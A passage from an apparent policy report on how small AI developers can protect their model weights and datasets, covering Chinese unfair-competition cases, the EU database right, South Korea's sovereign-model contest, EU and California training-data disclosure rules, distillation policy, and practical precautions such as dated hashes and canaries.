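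Zhong Lun describes how Douyin developed its model. Douyin decided that the drawings should resemble the person and look attractive, then hired illustrators to draw manga versions of more than 50,000 photographs. It started with CycleGAN, an open-source model for converting images from one style to another, changed its structure, and trained it on the pairs of photographs and drawings. When Douyin could not fix flaws by adjusting the model, illustrators corrected the drawings by hand.

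One piece of evidence of copying was that the two effects turned the same photographs into very similar drawings with similar flaws, while other companies' manga effects gave clearly different results. Experts then compared the models and found them largely identical in structure, data from the convolutional layers (which detect visual patterns), resolution and activation functions (the formulas that shape each layer's output). The few differences had little effect on the drawings. The experts thought it unlikely that two companies had designed such similar models independently.

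Yiruike said it had hired an outside developer to make its effect, but it did not produce adequate records of the work. Experts said technicians could extract and decrypt Douyin's model, so Yiruike could have obtained it. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) reports that the appeal court concluded Yiruike had "highly probably" used the model directly. Nobody seems to have calculated how often unrelated models would match this closely, but the other companies' effects at least provided a comparison.

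Once Douyin had shown access and close similarity, Yiruike had to prove that it had developed its model independently. Putting this burden on the defendant would help a small developer a great deal, since the defendant has the training records.

Douyin had also claimed copyright in the drawings that the effect produced, though not in the weights. The trial court rejected this claim, reasoning that collecting data and building a tool did not count as creating the drawings, and that users had almost no room for creative choice because a given photograph led to much the same drawing. Neither side appealed on this point, so the appeal court did not consider it. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the appeal court ruled out copyright protection for the model, but according to Zhong Lun, the judges did not decide that.

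Douyin won under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general rule on honesty and business ethics. The appeal court reasoned as follows:

1. The companies were direct competitors, and no more specific rule covered what Yiruike had done.
2. Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained users and income from it, so it had an interest worth protecting.
3. Using another company's trained structure and weights without permission broke the accepted ethics of AI development.
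4. B612's effect could replace Douyin's, so the copying harmed Douyin's business.
5. Allowing such copying would reward free riders and weaken the incentive to develop new models.

Yiruike objected that Douyin had trained on illegally obtained photographs. The appeal court found that Yiruike had not shown a direct link between the photographs and the model's structure and weights. This is surprising, since the photographs were half of every training pair. Another court might take the objection more seriously, especially against a hobbyist who had trained a model on pirated books.

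Zhong Lun also explains why Douyin probably didn't bring a trade secret claim. There was no evidence that Yiruike had bribed anyone or hired away an employee. If its technicians had extracted the model from the app, Yiruike could have defended this as reverse engineering. Other developers who put their weights in a phone app may face the same problem.

Douyin asked for 5 million yuan in damages and about 240,000 yuan in costs. The trial court awarded 1.5 million and 100,000 yuan, or about $220,000 in total, and the appeal court upheld the judgment. China's Supreme People's Court later included the case in a list of typical cases, meant to help courts apply the law consistently. Xu (2025), in *The Evolving China's Judicial Practice in Anti-Unfair Competition*, presents the ruling as a way to protect new kinds of competitive interest.

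Douyin, the larger firm, won. It could afford the illustrators, the experts and two rounds of litigation, and it could cite the users its popular product had lost. A hobbyist who doesn't sell anything might struggle to show any competitive interest.

OFweek, an industry news site, reports that the Chinese company Meishe won 82.7 million yuan from Douyin because Douyin had copied its source code. That is about 50 times what Douyin won from Yiruike. The two cases differ too much to compare closely, but Meishe had the advantage that copyright clearly covers code.

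The speech dataset case may be more encouraging for a small developer. Although the published recordings were not a trade secret, the courts held that a competitor had acted unfairly by offering them outside the terms of the open licence. The owner received 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) plus 2,300 yuan in costs. A Chinese court could apply the same reasoning to open weights, though the casebook warns judges not to treat unfair competition law as a "master key" for every new technology.

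Developers elsewhere can't count on a similar result. English law has no general claim for unfair competition, and in the United States federal copyright law overrides many state claims about copying.

### The EU database right

The EU database right, which Icecat is using against OpenAI, might also cover weights. An EU-based developer would have to prove that the weights form a database, that this database required the right kind of investment, and that the company copied a substantial part of it. A court could then ban the use and award damages. According to Wolters Kluwer's article, weights can qualify, but the first two requirements present difficulties.

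EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items, arranged systematically, that people can look up individually. The definition expressly includes numbers, and a program can find any weight by its layer and position. The objection to treating weights as a database is that the items must keep their value when separated, and one weight out of 7 billion conveys no information by itself. Wolters Kluwer cites in reply a 2015 case in which the Court of Justice treated a topographical map as a database and considered the extracted information's value to others. Other developers do value weights, but as whole files or layers, whereas a single point on a map is useful by itself.

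The investment requirement is harder to meet, because the 2004 horse-racing ruling excludes money spent on creating data, and training appears to create the weights. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the weights represent information already present in the training data, so training could count as collecting or organising that information. This seems unconvincing, since almost any calculation could count as collecting by the same reasoning.

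If a court accepted the argument, open-weight developers in the EU could enforce licence conditions against people who had never agreed to them, such as the company that downloaded Ben's copy. They might also be able to control models fine-tuned from their own. But fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, so a judge would have to decide how much of the original database was left. For now, a small developer who relied on this right would have to pay for a test case.

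### A two-person firm and a large one

In an invented example, two people in Leipzig fine-tune Mistral 7B, whose licence allows this, to read lift engineers' fault reports and suggest which part has failed. They spend €80,000, mostly on paying retired engineers to label 12,000 reports. They keep the weights private but lend a copy to a lift-maintenance company under a confidentiality agreement.

A year later a large software firm releases a maintenance app with a similar assistant. The pair obtain the app's model file, subtract Mistral's weights from both models and find that the remaining changes have a cosine similarity of 0.97. They also learn that an engineer from the maintenance company now works for the software firm.

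The pair's best claim is for trade secret misappropriation. The weights were private, and the confidentiality agreement is good evidence that the pair took reasonable measures to keep them secret. The engineer's move suggests how the firm got the file, though the xAI case shows that a new job alone proves little. The 0.97 match is evidence that the firm used the weights, and xAI lacked such evidence of use. If the pair send the firm their results, the firm will find it hard to claim it didn't know where the weights came from. A court could ban the firm from using the weights and set a royalty.

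The pair could also sue the maintenance company for breach of contract if its employee passed on the file, but they have no contract with the software firm. German unfair competition law can help against an imitator who dishonestly obtained the necessary knowledge or documents, but the pair would need much the same evidence as for the trade secret claim.

Copyright might get the owners a quick takedown from an app store, but if the software firm objected, they would have to defend an untested right in court. The database right is also untested for weights. The owners' collection of labelled reports looks more like a database than the weights do, but the firm took only the weights.

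The result would be very different if the pair had published the weights under a non-commercial licence and the firm had downloaded them:

| Route | Private weights that leaked | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Untested | Untested, but the licence is much stronger if it applies |
| Trade secrets | Good, with evidence of how the file travelled | None |
| Licence or contract | Good against the maintenance company if it was the source, none against the software firm | Possible if the firm accepted the licence, poor if it used a re-uploaded copy |
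| Unfair competition | Possible in Germany, and in China if both firms compete there | Weak in Germany, possible in China |
| EU database right | Weak | Weak |

Even the trade secret claim might not bring much money. If the assistant earns the software firm €1 million a year and a court sets a royalty of 4 per cent, the owner would receive €80,000 for two years of use. In the United States, where each side normally pays its own lawyers, the case could easily cost more than that. In Germany the loser pays costs on a scale linked to the amount in dispute, which makes a small claim more realistic.

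A ban would put more pressure on the software firm than the royalty would. The firm would have to withdraw the assistant or train its own, which would probably cost about the €80,000 that the pair spent. Unless it needs the assistant urgently, it has little reason to offer them much more than that to settle.

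## Disclosure rules and protective steps for small developers

A developer can sue only after learning that someone has used their work, and a company that quietly reuses weights or data has little reason to disclose it. Disclosure rules could help developers find out. The EU and California require companies to publish some information about their training data. South Korea went furthest, inspecting how companies had made their models before giving them more public money.

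### South Korea's "from scratch" contest

In June 2025 the South Korean government announced a project to build AI models that Korean organisations could train, change and run without depending on a foreign company. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes it as a tournament with a government budget of about $350 million. Five teams received computing power and data, and the ministry planned to drop the weakest about every six months. The call for proposals required a Korean team to do everything from design to pre-training, with no licensing problems over anyone else's model. People shortened this to "from scratch".

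Naver Cloud, part of the Korean internet company Naver, entered a model that handles text, images and sound. Around the New Year, developers compared its image encoder with one from Alibaba's Qwen models. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51 per cent and a Pearson correlation of at least 98.98 per cent. The dispute over Solar Open showed that the correlation is better evidence than the cosine similarity.

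Naver admitted using the encoder and defended the choice. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*, Naver compared the encoder to an optic nerve and the language model, which it had trained itself, to a brain. It said it had its own vision technology and could replace the encoder later. Critics replied that an encoder also determines which parts of a picture matter. Industry sources put the encoder at about 12 per cent of the model's weights.

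The science ministry eliminated Naver on 15 January 2026. The vice-minister, Ryu Je-myung, accepted that the encoders were open source and free of licensing problems, but objected that Naver had kept their weights frozen instead of training them. He said teams should not be "free-riding on someone else's training experience", according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). A team could use an outside design, but it had to reset the weights and train them itself. Naver's explanation that it had its own encoders came too late to count.

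Accounts differ on whether the encoder was frozen. Lee's article says Naver had trained it further. A frozen copy should match its source exactly, so a correlation of 98.98 per cent fits light training better, unless the developers compared the wrong version of Qwen. Light training probably wouldn't have changed the outcome for Naver, because the weights would still have started as Alibaba's.

Naver had a fair complaint about the rules. About a week before the decision, a ministry official told The Asia Business Daily that the ministry had set no specific criteria for "from scratch". According to Kan and colleagues, the teams had already submitted their models when the government decided that even auxiliary parts needed fresh weights. Ryu replied in The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) that the guidelines had included examples and that, as far as he knew,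 Naver had never asked.

The argument over the phrase is partly about what the project was for. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that what matters is the right to modify and run a model independently, wherever its weights came from. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University thought a model meant for national infrastructure should carry no risk of dependence. Some critics feared Alibaba might change its licence. An irrevocable licence such as Apache 2.0 would remove most of that risk, since new terms would apply only to later versions.

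Naver broke a contest rule, but no public evidence shows that it broke a licence, and it named the encoders in its own technical report. The case is therefore neither theft nor undisclosed reuse, but the ministry's checks are still a useful example. Ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). If Japan's GENIAC programme had done the same with Rakuten AI 3.0, DeepSeek's part in the model would probably have become known before the launch.

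The ministry was much more lenient about missing credit, the usual complaint from small developers. Its experts criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had cited their sources, but treated this as an ethical shortcoming and let both teams advance. The ministry promised finer scoring based on how much training a team had done itself. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reported in October that the ministry expected to choose two finalists in February 2027.

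### The EU's public summary of training data

Few companies depend on ministry funding, so a general disclosure rule has to work without inspectors. The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which are roughly those that took more than 10²³ calculations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Since 2 August 2025, anyone who puts a new one on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training data on an official form. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to do the same.

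Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments passed in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists unchanged dates for general-purpose models.

The form, in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), would tell some small developers much more than others:

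| Whose work the company used | What it must publish |
|---|---|
| Maker of a public dataset | Name and link, if the dataset exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data of that type used; otherwise only a general description of such datasets |
| Owner of a private, unlicensed dataset | The name, if people already know of the dataset; otherwise a general description |
| Owner of a scraped website | The domain, if it is among the top 10 per cent by amount of content |
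| Developer of a model whose outputs it trained on | The name, if this is a general-purpose model on the market; otherwise some information about the model |
| Customers who typed things into its products | Whether it trained on such data, and a general description of the products |

The 3 per cent rule leaves out nearly every hobbyist. A company that trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text must name only datasets of more than 300 billion tokens, and a collection of 10 million tokens is 30,000 times too small. Even Books3 would be borderline. Together with Project Gutenberg, it supplied 4.5 per cent of the tokens used to train the first LLaMA, but the form's threshold applies to a dataset's size, which doesn't count any repeated use in training.

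The form might help Icecat more. Icecat's server logs show only that OpenAI's crawler visited, while the form lists domains whose content went into training. If Icecat's domain were listed, OpenAI could hardly deny using its pages. Tristan Buckmaster would learn from the form only whether OpenAI trains on customers' prompts at all. A company that had secretly distilled Claude would have to publish evidence against itself, and the AI Office, which enforces these rules, doesn't check individual works.

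Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) had found only four summaries by 20 January 2026, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best came from the Swiss project behind Apertus. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, described it as a fine-tuned version of Mistral. In a similar document for its Phi-4 model, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained the model on public data by stating that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

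That count was made before fines were possible. The AI Office still prefers to talk to companies first and expects to use its formal powers only if that fails, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. In March 2026 the European Parliament recommended an itemised list of every copyrighted work used in training, according to the law firm Steptoe, but the recommendation did not change the form.

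### When a modified model needs its own summary

The form also has a line for the source model, but a company that modifies someone else's model must fill it in only if it counts as the "provider" of the result. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't explain when that happens. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the company becomes a provider if its added training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*.

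Cursor said that the Kimi base supplied about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2. If Moonshot's training counts as 1 unit, Cursor's counts as 3, which is nine times the threshold:

| Source model's share of total compute | Added training, relative to the original | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | No |
| 75% | 0.33 | No, but any more training would do it |
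| 25% (Composer 2) | 3 | Yes |
| 15% (Composer 2.5) | 5.7 | Yes |

Based on these figures, Cursor had to name K2.5 in a public summary when it offered Composer 2 in the EU. It also had to describe the data it had added, but not Moonshot's data. Cursor could argue that a coding model isn't general-purpose. In March 2026, the Commission could not yet fine Cursor.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its total training exceeds 10²⁵ calculations. If the base model accounted for a quarter of that total, as with Composer 2, any base that took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations would put the finished model over the threshold. Its provider would then have heavier duties, and would also have to test for serious risks and report incidents.

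Many developers who modify a model can't find out how much compute was used to train the original. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the guidelines substitute fixed figures in this case. For an ordinary model, the figure is a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, about what it takes to train a 7-billion-weight model on 800 billion tokens.

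The test is the reverse of what a developer who wants credit would need, because a company must name its source if it adds a great deal to a model but not if it fine-tunes the model lightly and renames it. Llama3-V would have been far below the threshold, and the Rakuten and HUMAIN models probably were too. A chain of modifications can also stay below it. Llemma's two stages of further training together came to more than a third of Llama 2's training, but a different developer did each stage, and neither stage reached a third by itself.

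### California's law

California's training-data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and has no compute threshold. It covers generative AI systems offered to Californians since the start of 2022. Anyone who substantially modifies one, including by fine-tuning, counts as a developer. The developer must post a summary of its training datasets that states their sources or owners, roughly how many items they contain, whether they include copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them.

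A light fine-tune can therefore trigger the disclosure duty, which makes the law broader than the EU's. But developers have to disclose only their datasets, not their source models. Cursor could have complied by describing its own code data without mentioning Kimi. A company that distils another model has to disclose that it used synthetic data, but not which model produced it. The law requires only a "high-level summary" and sets no penalty of its own.

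### What model platforms record

Hugging Face already lets uploaders name the base model and say whether the new one is a fine-tune, a merge, an adapter (a small add-on such as a LoRA) or a quantised copy, and then displays the models as a family tree. Nothing makes uploaders fill this in truthfully. Civitai's pages also list a base, but usually a broad family such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which thousands of models share.

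Many developers don't document their models or pass on licence notices. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study in which only 44.2 per cent of models on Hugging Face had a model card, the page that describes a model. The rates Jewitt and colleagues found imply that only about 1.6 per cent of dataset licence notices would be carried into a model and then into an application, if the losses at the two steps are independent.

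A platform could itself flag any upload that closely matched an undeclared parent, using the small fingerprints that Tang and colleagues propose. Two million of these would fit in 600 gigabytes. Making them would be harder than storing them, because the platform would have to run every model. This check would probably have caught Llama3-V on the day it appeared, but it could not have caught Composer 2, whose weights Cursor never published.

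### American policy on distillation

The US government has treated copying through outputs as a national security issue. In April 2026 the White House science office accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. Officials made a similar claim about Kimi K3 in July, and several agencies backed Anthropic's accusations in September.

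American companies also distill other developers' models. In court this year, Elon Musk admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and called it standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. If a large American company distilled a small American developer's model, nothing in the policy so far would help the small developer, which would still have to find the evidence and pay for the lawsuit.

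Small developers could gain indirectly if a court ruled that mass collection of a model's answers was an improper way to get a trade secret. Beck Reed Riden thinks the Compulife case, which involved millions of insurance quotes, supports such a ruling. But the same ruling could hurt a start-up that builds on an open-weight model if it later emerges that the model's maker distilled it from Claude. Trade secret law applies to people who had reason to know of a misappropriation, and a public accusation by the government might give every later user that reason, though nobody has tested this. For now the policy mainly benefits the largest laboratories, and it gives everyone who builds on Chinese open-weight models something extra to check.

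### What a small developer can do

Since none of these rules reliably protects them, small developers mostly have to rely on their own precautions. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Step | Main cost | Case it might have changed | Case it would not have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated hashes and saved training records | Minutes of work and some storage | CB's dispute with SeaArt, by showing who had the files first | The NovelAI leak, where nobody doubted whose weights they were |
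| Canaries | A few hours before release, and slightly less clean data | Icecat's claim, by separating its datasheets from the manufacturers' own pages | Books3, which Meta named openly |
| Access agreement before download | Fewer users, and time spent on requests | Re-uploads from Civitai, by identifying the first downloader | LLaMA, which leaked about a week after applications opened |
| Attribution clause | Fewer commercial users, and perhaps a lawyer's fee | Rakuten AI 3.0, whose publicity did not have to name DeepSeek | Composer 2, since K2.5's licence already had one |
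| Hosting the model instead of releasing it | About $17,500 a year for one chip at $2 an hour, running constantly | Llama3-V, since the students would have had no file to copy | NovelAI, which hosted its model and lost the weights anyway |
| Keeping the weights entirely private | No users, income or reputation from the model | Miqu, if Mistral had not given a customer the file | Any case about a public dataset |

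Posting a file's hash somewhere that records dates reliably proves that the developer had the file by that date. It doesn't prove who made the file, so training records matter more. Upstage cleared itself with logs and checkpoints. The test by Kuditipudi and colleagues needs the order of the training examples, and for a million examples that list takes about 8 megabytes.

A hash can also prove that the owner of a canary chose it before testing the model. The volunteer with the knitting patterns can write down all 1,000 codes, mark the one she published, and post a hash of the list on the same day. The hash reveals none of the codes. If she later shares the list, anyone can recalculate the hash and see that she hasn't changed the list.

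Terms of use are cheap to write and seem to hold up better in court than trade secret or copyright claims. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI assistant for doctors, accused a competitor, Doximity, of prompting the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. Steptoe reports that OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret and copyright claims, but its contract claims survived a motion to dismiss. In a second case, OpenEvidence alleged that another company had used just over 600 questions to build an imitation, and it again relied on contract, not trade secrets.

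Steptoe also recommends limits on how fast customers can send queries, but no practical limit would have stopped 600 questions. A click-through agreement would at least show that the customer had accepted a ban on copying. Hugging Face lets a model's owner require such an agreement before a download, but it wouldn't bind a company that found the file on another site.

The right combination of steps depends on what the developer wants. Someone who mainly wants credit should probably publish, with an attribution clause, a canary and a dated hash. The two people with the parish-register model earn their living from data that nobody else has, so they should keep their weights and dataset private. If they host the model, a patient customer could still distill it.

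### The case against heavier rules

Stricter disclosure rules could easily hurt the small developers they are meant to help. Small and open projects published most of the training-data summaries required by the EU AI Act that Blankvoort's team found, while the six best-known companies had published none. The Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but they must still publish the summary and have a copyright policy. The main concession to small firms is that they can list fewer of the websites they scraped.

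Honest disclosure also attracts lawsuits. Authors sued Nvidia by citing what it had written about its own models, and EleutherAI said publicly where Books3 came from. Many hobbyists' datasets contain other people's work. Requiring hobbyists to itemise that work would give rights holders a list of targets who can't afford lawyers, while a large company that disclosed nothing might pay an occasional fine. Large companies object for other reasons. xAI sued in December 2025 to block California's law, arguing that it would force the company to give away trade secrets.

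Bans on reuse would be worse for small developers than disclosure rules, since most of them start from someone else's weights. A start-up of fewer than 30 people trained the Korean model Motif 3 from scratch, and Kan and colleagues put the total compute cost at about $15 million. That is very cheap for a model of its quality, but far more than a hobbyist could afford.

The EU's rules for model providers do not currently apply to hobbyists. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ calculations, a tiny fraction of either computation threshold. Lowering the thresholds to cover companies that relabel other people's models would cover hobbyists too.

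A narrower duty seems easier to justify. Anyone who releases or sells a derived model would have to name its immediate source. Someone who fine-tunes a model could comply with one line of text. The rule would have covered Composer 2, Rakuten AI 3.0 and HUMAIN M3 without requiring anyone to list training documents. It would be harder on people who merge models, because some don't know which models they used, like the maker of an anime model who forgot what had gone into it.
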